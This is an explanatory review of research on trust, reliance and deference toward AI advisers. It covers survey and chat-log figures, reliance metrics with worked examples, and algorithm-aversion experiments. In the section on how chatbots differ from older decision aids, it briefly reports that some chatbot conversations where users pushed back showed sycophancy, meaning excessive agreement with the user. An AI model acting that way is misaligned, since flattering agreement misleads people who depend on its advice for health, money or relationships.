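# How people take advice from AI: trust, reliance and deference

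## What it means to trust, rely on and defer to an AI adviser

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude what to do about their health, work, money and relationships. An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a person a recommendation when asked and leaves the decision to them. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether people believe the advice, whether they act on it, and whether they can tell good advice from bad.

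Suppose a woman who has had a cough for several weeks asks a chatbot whether she should see a doctor, and it answers that she should. Trust is an attitude, in this case her expectation that the answer will help her, although she cannot be certain of it. Reliance is a behaviour, such as booking the appointment. Deference is booking it, or coming to believe that the cough needs attention, only because of the chatbot's answer and without having weighed the reasons.

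The line between attitude and behaviour is a standard one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, define trust as the attitude that a system will help its users in an uncertain situation, and reliance as what users observably do with its advice. Deference is harder to observe, because a woman who defers and a woman who weighs the reasons may book the same appointment. (When deference is reasonable is a question that philosophers have argued over at length.)

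Trust, reliance and deference can each occur without the others. People rely on systems they distrust when they have nothing better, a possibility that Raees and Papangelis also raise. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the company's own assistant, reports that some users told Claude they had come to an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. If the woman with the cough is in that position, she may still prefer a doubtful answer to none.

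Survey data also support this, though less directly. In a Pew Research Center survey, 21% of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI still use chatbots for health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). An earlier Pew survey found that adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI and are also more likely than older adults to expect it to harm them and society (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). These figures are only suggestive, because people can worry about AI in general without distrusting a particular answer about a cough.

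A person can also trust an adviser without relying on it. The woman might think the chatbot is probably right but stay at home anyway, because she cannot take the morning off or is afraid of what the doctor might find. An observer who saw only her behaviour would conclude that she had dismissed the advice.

Deference is distinct from both trust and reliance. Suppose she and her husband disagree about going to the doctor and settle it by doing whatever the chatbot recommends, though neither of them thinks much of it. They defer to the chatbot with hardly any trust in it. Or suppose she asks for its reasons, compares them with what she knows of her own history, finds them good and goes. She has then relied on the advice without deferring to the chatbot.

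Some authors call the acceptance of advice "demonstrated trust", so a paper on trust may report only what people did. Whether people say they trust AI is also weak evidence of how well they use it. Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent experiments that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI in the right cases.

### The judge and the adviser

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied advice using what they call a judge-advisor system, in which one party gives advice and the other, the judge, makes the decision. The judge need not outrank the adviser. A patient consulting a doctor is a judge, and so is someone asking a friend about a used car, as long as they have the final say.

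Advice in this tradition includes four kinds of help. An adviser can recommend an option, such as seeing a doctor this week about a lasting cough, or warn against one, such as waiting for the cough to clear up by itself. An adviser can also supply information without recommending anything, such as what tends to cause a lasting cough, or help with the process of deciding, such as by suggesting what to write down before the appointment. Chatbots give all four kinds, often in a single reply, so it is less clear than in the laboratory what counts as following the advice.

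Experimenters often have the judge record an answer of her own, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Without the first answer, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had persuaded the woman to see a doctor or she had meant to go all along. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a stepwise design like this and 4 showed the advice together with the question (some did both). Researchers' formulas for measuring reliance also compare the first and final answers.

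The design differs from ordinary chatbot use, where few people write down their own answer before they ask. Someone who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from someone who has not made up her mind.

Once the woman's first answer is on record, under-reliance and over-reliance are easy to define. Suppose a doctor who knew the whole story would want to see her. She under-relies on the chatbot if she meant to wait, it tells her to go, and she waits anyway, because she has rejected right advice when her own answer was wrong. She over-relies on it if she meant to go, it tells her the cough will pass, and she stays at home, because she has followed wrong advice when her own answer was right.

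Over-reliance can be defined broadly or strictly. Raees and Papangelis count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. But if the woman already meant to wait when the chatbot wrongly told her to, the advice did not change what she did, though it may have made her surer of her mistake and she lost a chance to be corrected. The stricter definition, which depends on what she would have done without the advice, excludes this case. Two experimenters with the same data can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance.

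Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will mostly do well, but Raees and Papangelis do not call this appropriate, because she is merely complying and would accept the errors too. One decision can therefore hardly establish appropriate reliance. If the woman follows good advice about her cough, she may have recognised it as good or may simply follow all advice. To tell which, an observer would have to see what she does when the chatbot is wrong.

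Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to say whether advice was right, because people who ask about coughs, job offers and marriages have no known answers to check it against. If an AI tells someone with a cough to see a doctor and the doctor finds nothing, that does not make the advice wrong. It has to be judged on what was known when the person asked. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using questions they already have the answers to.

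### How a chatbot differs from earlier decision aids

Older decision aids, such as credit-scoring programs and tools for reading scans, took a fixed set of inputs and returned one prediction on one kind of task, which the user could accept or reject. Much of the theory of how people treat machine advice developed around such tools, and chatbots differ from them in several ways.

An AI adviser converses with the person it advises, so its advice can change while the person is deciding. Someone asking about a cough can reply that they have had coughs like this before, and the chatbot may soften its recommendation. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations seeking guidance on relationships, and in 15% on average in other areas. An automatic classifier judged that 18% of conversations with pushback contained sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the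 user, compared with 9% of those without. Pushback may not have caused the difference, since the conversations may have differed in other ways. Advice that changes during the conversation is still a problem for the judge-advisor picture, in which the advice is fixed and only the judge's opinion can change. A person who persuades a chatbot to change its advice and then follows the new advice is relying partly on their own judgment.

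The same chatbot also answers questions on nearly everything. A user of a credit-scoring program could at least learn over time how good it was at credit scoring. The woman with the cough may have formed her opinion of the chatbot when it helped her with spreadsheets and holiday plans, where she could check how things turned out, and then applied it to medical advice whose results she cannot see.

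An AI adviser can also know a good deal about the user. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages were not, but pointed to anxious thoughts the user had described earlier in the conversation. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can connect to a user's email and calendar and point out changes there without being asked. This is unsolicited advice, which people tend to use less than advice they have requested, at least when it comes from other people. The agents can also carry out tasks, which makes "adviser" a less accurate word for them, although the user still confirms every payment.

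The chatbot still depends mostly on what the user tells it. A doctor can listen to the woman's chest, but the chatbot has only her description, which leaves out whatever she did not think to mention. In a quarrel between two people, it usually has only one side of the story.

Finally, it gives reasons on request. This is probably the most important difference for deference, because someone who can ask "why?" can weigh the advice herself. But the reasons come from the same system as the recommendation, and a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer. To check the advice, she needs something outside the conversation, such as her own knowledge or another source.

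### How many people ask, and about what

Surveys record what people say they do. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots, up from 49% in February, a difference that could be sampling error. In August 2024, 33% said they had *ever used* one. That question should, if anything, include more people than a question about current use, so the growth since then is real.

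Advice is a smaller part of chatbot use than search. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that in the February survey, 42% of adults said they use chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice. The list does not include money or legal trouble.

Health is the best-documented subject. In the June survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter do so to work out what is causing symptoms. Like the woman with the cough, 15% of adults, or 29% of those who use chatbots, ask a chatbot whether to go to a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% among adults under 30 to 17% among those 65 and over. It rises with income, from 28% in the lower tier to 48% in the upper, which doesn't quite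 fit the idea that chatbots are mainly a substitute for care people cannot afford. Both could be true if richer people use chatbots more for everything, while cost matters more to the poorer people who do use them.

These percentages depend heavily on the wording of the question. The rise from 20% in February to 34% in June is too large to attribute to four months of growth, and more likely reflects the change from one item about "medical advice" to eight specific prompts. Other surveys fall in between. PBS reports a late-February poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which about 3 in 10 adults had looked to AI for health information in the past year, while about 8 in 10 had gone to a doctor or other professional. In an earlier Pew survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, 22% got health information from chatbots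 at least sometimes and 85% from healthcare providers. The share of US adults who use AI for health information is therefore best given only as between a fifth and a third, and most of them presumably ask a professional at other times.

Usage logs record what people type, so they don't depend on self-reports. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The filter excluded requests for objective information, so "Should I see a doctor about this cough?" would count but "What causes a long cough?" would not. Claude's users are not typical of the population, and the classifier, itself a Claude model,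 makes mistakes.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers individual accounts, sorts messages differently. The leading uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, and outside work the largest category is "asking", as opposed to having ChatGPT produce something. Neither "practical guidance" nor "asking" is a count of advice-seeking, because both include other uses. "Asking" includes looking up plain facts, and ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* explains that "practical guidance" includes tutoring and brainstorming.

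Advice can look common in surveys and rare in chat logs because surveys count people while logs count conversations. A tenth of US adults say they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, while relationship guidance makes up less than 1% of Claude conversations (12% of 6%). Someone who asks about a marriage once and about spreadsheets every day would count toward the survey's tenth, but only one of their many logged conversations would be about relationships.

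Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. At a press briefing on December 2, 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion users a week, according to Mediasat, which cites Business Insider. The company's own figure covers every use, including homework and translation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said people moved into finance and health questions over the past year, though he gave no shares for either.

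Neither the surveys nor the logs show whether advice from AI changes what people think or do. Pew asked people why they use chatbots for health and how helpful they find the answers, but people can find an answer helpful without acting on it. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. To study these effects, researchers have turned mainly to experiments, from which they have drawn three views.

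One view is that people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a human. A second is that they accept an algorithm's advice too readily, relying on it instead of checking for themselves. A third is that they respond mostly to how good and useful the advice seems, and care much less about who or what gave it.

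## How reliance and over-reliance are measured

How researchers measure reliance partly determines whether people seem to resist AI advice or accept too much of it. Two formulas applied to the same decisions can give over-reliance figures of 15% and 80%.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

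Suppose the woman with the cough wants to know what a chest X-ray will cost. She guesses $100, the chatbot estimates $200, and she settles on $140. The weight is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4, so she has moved 40% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot's estimate, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

Weights can fall outside that range. If she had settled on $220, she would have gone past the advice, and the weight would be 1.2. If she had settled on $90, she would have moved away from the advice, and the weight would be −0.1. Researchers have to decide whether to keep such values, and their decision changes the average.

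If her first guess had been $200, the same as the advice, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. Researchers have to drop such cases, even though the advice may have made her more confident in her figure. Near matches can inflate the weight. If she guessed $198 and ended at $205, the weight would be 3.5, because she moved seven dollars when the advice was only two dollars from her guess.

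An average weight can also hide how people behave. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way, or that four people in ten adopted the chatbot's figure and the other six ignored it. Nor does the weight show whether moving was wise. If the X-ray costs $200, the woman moved too little, and if it costs $100, she should not have moved at all. (The best weight depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with her.)

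Only one of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used weight of advice, because nearly all had people choose between options. Their appendix swaps the formula's numerator and denominator, which would give the woman a weight of 2.5.

### Agreement and switching

For choices between options, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give two simple formulas:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's / all decisions

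switch rate = decisions in which the user switched to the AI's answer / decisions in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's

Imagine a user who makes 100 decisions, each with two options.

| Who is right at first | Decisions | What the user does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the shared answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches in 21, keeps her own answer in 9 | 21 |
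| Only the user | 10 | Holds firm in 4, switches in 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 |

Suppose a person makes 100 decisions with advice from an AI, and her final answer matches the AI's in 87 of them. Her agreement rate of 87% overstates her reliance, because in 60 of those decisions she had given the same answer before she saw the advice. She would have had an agreement rate of 60% without ever looking at it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that agreement does not distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who already agreed with it.

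The switch rate avoids this problem because it covers only the 40 disagreements. The user switched in 27 of them, or 67.5%. But this rate doesn't measure whether she was right to switch. If all 27 switches had been to correct advice, she would have finished with 87 correct answers. If 17 had been to correct advice and ten to wrong advice, she would have finished with 67. Her agreement and switch rates would have been the same in both cases.

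Researchers therefore often report accuracy as well, as 16 of the 22 experiments in the review did. The user's final accuracy is 75%, above the 60% she would have reached on her own but below the 80% she would have reached by always following the AI. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether she fell short by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

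Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these two errors with a pair of ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the user is wrong, the AI is right and the user switches / all cases in which the user is wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the user is right, the AI is wrong and the user holds firm / all cases in which the user is right and the AI is wrong

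In the example, relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The ratios leave out the 60 decisions in which the user's first answer matched the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when the final answer matches too, nobody can objectively tell whether the user relied on the AI or on herself.

Neither ratio means much alone, because a user who accepts all of the AI's advice has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and a user who rejects all of it has the reverse. A change that raises one ratio can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations listing features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

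Adding the two ratios gives a rough check on whether a person can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would score about 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to 1. The user in the example switches in 70% of disagreements when the AI is right and in 60% when it is wrong. Her ratios add up to 1.10, so she can barely tell right advice from wrong.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched almost as often when switching did harm (28% of cases) as when it helped (30%), so they may simply have been reluctant to change their answers.

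The ratios also show what the user in the example would have to do to beat 80%. Her number of right answers is

50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

This exceeds 80 only if three times her relative AI reliance, plus her relative self-reliance, exceeds 3. If she still held firm in only four of the ten cases where she alone was right, she would have to accept the AI's advice in at least 27 of the 30 cases where it alone was right (a ratio of 0.90), because 26 would bring her only to 80%. If she still accepted it in 21 of those 30, she would have to hold firm in all ten cases where she alone was right, and she would reach only 81%. If her relative AI reliance were two-thirds or less, no amount of self-reliance would be enough. With both ratios at 1, she would reach 90%, since she and the AI are both wrong in the last ten decisions.

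Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. The user does not meet this standard, although the advice raised her accuracy by 15 points. The standard is very hard to meet when the AI is much better than the person, and even a person who is quite good at telling right advice from wrong can fail it.

The two ratios have other weaknesses. They leave out ten of the user's 25 final errors, the ones in which the AI confirmed her mistake. They can also rest on very few cases. In the hotel experiment, each participant judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them, and people working alone were right only a little more than half the time. That left roughly four decisions per person for each ratio. The cases that count also depend on the person's own first answers, so an expert and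 a novice who see the same questions are scored on different subsets of them.

### When following wrong advice is the rational choice

Suppose the AI's mistakes in the example look just like its right answers. The user cannot tell the 30 disagreements in which it is right from the ten in which it is wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time, which gives her 80% accuracy. Her relative self-reliance will be 0, the worst possible score, although nobody with her information could have done better. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors follow no pattern, a person should go with whichever is more accurate, the AI or their own judgment. They designed their ratios for errors that people have some chance of detecting.

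Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, generalize this into an objection to grading reliance by the outcome of each decision. They instead grade the person's strategy by how well the person and the AI could each be expected to do, an idea they borrow from the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld. They also note that the usual definitions can give contradictory diagnoses. The user in the example does worse than the AI alone, which suggests she should follow it more, but she also accepted wrong advice in six of the ten cases where she had been right, which suggests she should follow it less.

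Their measure compares her with a rational decision-maker who sees the same question and the same two answers, and who knows how often each answer is right in cases that look like this one. It has four parts:

- The *reliance level* is how often the user goes with the AI when the two disagree. Here it is 27/40, the same as her switch rate.
- The *baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI and always following oneself. Here it is 80.
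- The *benchmark* is the score of the rational decision-maker, who picks the more promising answer each time.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best score that the rational decision-maker could get with the user's own reliance level.

Guo and colleagues then split the user's shortfall in two:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − user's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

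Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the example, suppose the 40 disagreements fall into two groups that the user can tell apart. Thirteen are on subjects she knows well, and she is right in eight of these and the AI in five. In the other 27, the AI is right in 25 and she is right in two. A rational user would keep her own answer in the 13 and follow the AI in the 27, for a benchmark of 50 + 8 + 25 = 83. She would still accept wrong advice twice and reject right advice five times. Outcome grading would count these as two cases of over-reliance and five of under-reliance, but she could not have foreseen any of them.

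The actual user also followed the AI in 27 of the 40 disagreements, so her reliance level is exactly right and her reliance loss is zero. She still finished at 75, eight points below the benchmark. That whole shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes to 8/3, or about 2.7 times the most she could have gained over always following the AI. She needs to learn where the AI goes wrong, and urging her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not teach her that.

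Measuring losses in points also avoids exaggerating harmless errors. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every level of reliance would earn the same score, so it would make no sense to call any of them too high.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to three experiments with prediction tools that predate today's chatbots. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed it too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost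 nothing by overruling it. An experiment like that can hardly show whether people can contribute anything beyond the AI's advice.

The benchmark is hard to work out when every case is a different text, because researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in a given kind of case. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound treats the experiment's data as the whole truth, so the rational decision-maker in effect knows every answer and again benefits from hindsight. In the example, it would raise the benchmark from 83 to 90 and the discrimination loss from eight points to 12. For the lower bound, they group similar cases. The main results use the upper bound and so may exaggerate how well people could have done, but Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold under the lower bound.

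The measure also assumes that the person ends up with either her own answer or the AI's, so it does not yet cover estimates like the $140 X-ray, where she can choose a figure between the two.

### Three views of the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They classify ten as taking the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

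Under the traditional view, over-reliance has a broad definition: any acceptance of wrong advice, whatever the user's first answer was. In the 100 decisions, the AI was wrong in 20 and the user ended up with its wrong answer in 16 of those, so her over-reliance is 80%.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, which counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. The user gave up a right answer for a wrong one in six of the ten cases where this was possible, or 60%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same six cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%.

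The dominance view, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, is about whether the technology's influence on a person did good or harm. It has a label for each of the eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers. This brings back the cases in which the AI confirms a person's mistake, which are labelled "detrimental reliance". Some of the labels conflict with other researchers' terms. When a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, the label is "beneficial over-reliance", but Schemmer and colleagues would call this correct reliance on the AI.

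Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, mostly online crowd workers, and in 45% the task was unrelated to what the participants knew. Seven used a simulated AI. People who classify birds or hotel reviews for a small payment have little reason to check advice carefully, so the amount of over-reliance in these experiments is a poor guide to how people use advice about their own health. Comparisons between groups within one experiment are safer, but even in these the review found that attempts to improve reliance had mixed results.

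In choosing the 22, Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these cruder measures are probably more common in the field than in their review.

### Recording a first answer or showing the advice at once

Guo and colleagues' measure, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance all require the person's own answer. When researchers show the advice together with the question, they can record only whether people followed or overrode it.

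*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as following right advice and overriding wrong advice. When there are only two options, this is the same as accuracy. So if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their "appropriate reliance", even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not make people noticeably more selective. Participants corrected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

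The third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed tested whether people use AI advice differently when they first record their own answer. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction along with the case, while the other made its own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first came closer to the best level of reliance, but were slightly worse at picking the cases in which to follow the AI.

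If that holds for chatbots, experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice will make people look better calibrated than they are in daily life. The evidence comes from a single re-analysis of an older tool, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving some participants no advice and comparing the groups, so that nobody has to commit to an answer beforehand. The difference between the groups shows the average effect of the advice but not which people changed their minds, so researchers cannot calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios from it.

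### Questionnaires and self-reports

Asking people how far they trust an AI is easier than observing what they do. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and belief followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice, so predicting a person's behaviour from their score alone would often give the wrong answer. People who made more use of the underlying evidence also tended to score lower, which suggests that a low score can go with careful checking as well as with dismissing the advice.

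Trust ratings can also stay about the same when behaviour changes. In the hotel experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, a change of borderline statistical significance. Average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

People can find one source's advice more convincing without acting on it more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI's advice as more convincing than a human's (5.01 versus 3.45 on average) and higher in quality, but neither kind of advice changed their incentivised behaviour. An experimenter who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the AI had much more influence.

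Some researchers ask people whether they would follow the advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, found that trust was the strongest correlate of intended reliance. But the same person rated both trust and intended reliance for the same advice, and someone in a generous mood may score both highly. People also risk nothing by saying they would move their savings.

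Asking people afterwards whether they followed the advice gets closer to measuring behaviour, and outside the laboratory researchers often have no other measure. But people may misremember, or give the answer that makes them look sensible. Even an honest answer doesn't show what they would have done without the advice.

### Signals in chat logs

Reliance is harder to measure in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures assume a single recommendation that a person accepts or rejects, whereas a chatbot may set out arguments for two options and recommend neither. If a person accepts the chatbot's argument but rejects its conclusion, it is unclear whether she has relied on it. The chatbot can also influence her gradually over many turns, through how it frames the problem as well as what it recommends. For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much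 of the chatbot's text remains in the final version, and for questions of fact, recording whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, tested whether the way people click, scroll, type, copy, paste and pause reveals over-reliance. A browser extension recorded this behaviour while 77 people, mostly students, completed three tasks with a chatbot: ranking survival items in a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by the extent to which those errors appeared in what participants submitted.

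Liu and colleagues grouped these sequences of actions by similarity and found five patterns connected with over-reliance. People who let few errors through read the task carefully at the start, worked more independently once they had checked the chatbot's answer, and edited what they pasted. People who let many through skipped the careful reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the wrong information. Asking a follow-up question is therefore weak evidence that someone is checking, at least when the question goes to the same chatbot that made the mistake.

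Because the researchers planted the errors, they knew exactly where the chatbot was wrong, which ordinary logs don't record. But they also set time limits that made its help necessary and told participants to use it or risk lower pay, so some of the copying may reflect haste more than misplaced confidence. The patterns are also correlations, and they come from tasks that end in a written product. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor has nothing to paste, and the log doesn't show whether she books an appointment.

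For advice of that kind, Ibrahim and colleagues propose following up with people days or weeks later and judging their reliance by the results. They define over-reliance as relying on the chatbot and not getting the outcome one wanted. This works where no answer key exists, but it again judges people by outcome, and more severely than Schemmer and colleagues do, because a person can count as over-relying even when the advice was not wrong.

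## The case that people resist advice from machines

On this view, people give too little weight to advice from anyone, and even less to advice from a machine.

### People discount human advice too

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term "egocentric discounting" for people's habit of discounting others' opinions. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured it by asking 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Each student then saw their estimate next to another student's and gave a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5.

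These advisers were the students' peers, so neither party was more likely to be right, and the students would usually have done better to average the two estimates. In Yaniv's sample question, the first guess is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the guess is 36 years too late and the advice 39 years too early. Their average is off by less than two years. A student who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would answer 1885, which is off by 16. Averaging works especially well here because the two errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. But when both fall on the same side, the error of the average is midway between the two errors, so someone who can't tell which estimate is better loses little by averaging.

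*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their judgments 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. They took the adviser's quality into account, but gave even the good-sounding advisers slightly less than half the weight, when an adviser who knows more than the participant deserves more than half.

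In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they gave 89 people seven artificial advisers, some better than the participant and some worse. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), advice improved people's performance by less than it could have, and the shortfall was especially large with the best advisers. It persisted even when participants were told how good both they and the adviser were. Participants seemed to accept that an adviser was better on average, but not that it was better in the case they were judging.

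Yaniv attributes this discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not the adviser's. The woman with the cough may think an X-ray costs $100 because a friend paid that, but not know where the chatbot's $200 came from. If people weigh opinions by the evidence they can call to mind, they will usually favor their own. People who know more should then discount advice more, and Yaniv found that they do. Bailey and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this explanation. If it is right, people should discount advice from chatbots less than they discounted advice from Yaniv's anonymous students, because chatbots give reasons on request.

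Yaniv also found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their first estimate. This is reasonable when a wild figure suggests the adviser made a mistake, but it also means people resist advice most when their own guess is badly wrong.

A different explanation, which Bailey and colleagues attribute to Yaniv and Kleinberger, is that the harm from bad advice affects people more than the benefit of good advice, so they treat an average adviser much like a bad one. The pooled figures fit this, since the weight people give neutral advisers is closer to what they give poor advisers than to what they give good ones.

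Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit, even if it looks like a mistake in experiments. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that in everyday life trusting people too readily can have serious consequences.

Since people discount advice from everyone, someone who ignores a chatbot is not necessarily averse to machines. To show algorithm aversion, researchers have to compare how people treat advice from a machine and from a human.

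### What happens when people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well business students had done in their degree. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how each student had done. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and got the same feedback. A third saw both sets of results, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

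The model was the better bet, worth $1.78 on average against $1.38 for participants' own forecasts. But people who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, and this was true even of those who had watched it beat them. Their confidence ratings, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot), suggest why:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
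|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point, but seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They also found it when people chose between the model and another participant. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Among these people alone, the effect was not statistically significant in the smaller of the two airline experiments, but it was clear in a replication with 1,036 people.

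Among people in the replication who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% still bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed to the drop. Control participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it typically got only about six right.

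The experiments are less informative about AI advisers, because participants had to hand over the decision completely or not at all. The woman with the cough can follow a chatbot's advice on one question and ignore it on the next. Someone who would never let a formula decide for her might still give its advice a lot of weight.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up paper, cites evidence from outside the laboratory. In a survey of 240 firms, many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. This fits the view that people resist advice from machines, although firms that use algorithms may also be better run in other ways.

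### Why machines might seem unsuitable

Psychologists had suggested reasons for resistance long before these experiments, though Dietvorst and colleagues note that most of this earlier writing relied on anecdote. The reasons they list include the beliefs that algorithms cannot learn or properly consider an individual, that they are dehumanising, and that it is unethical to let them make important decisions.

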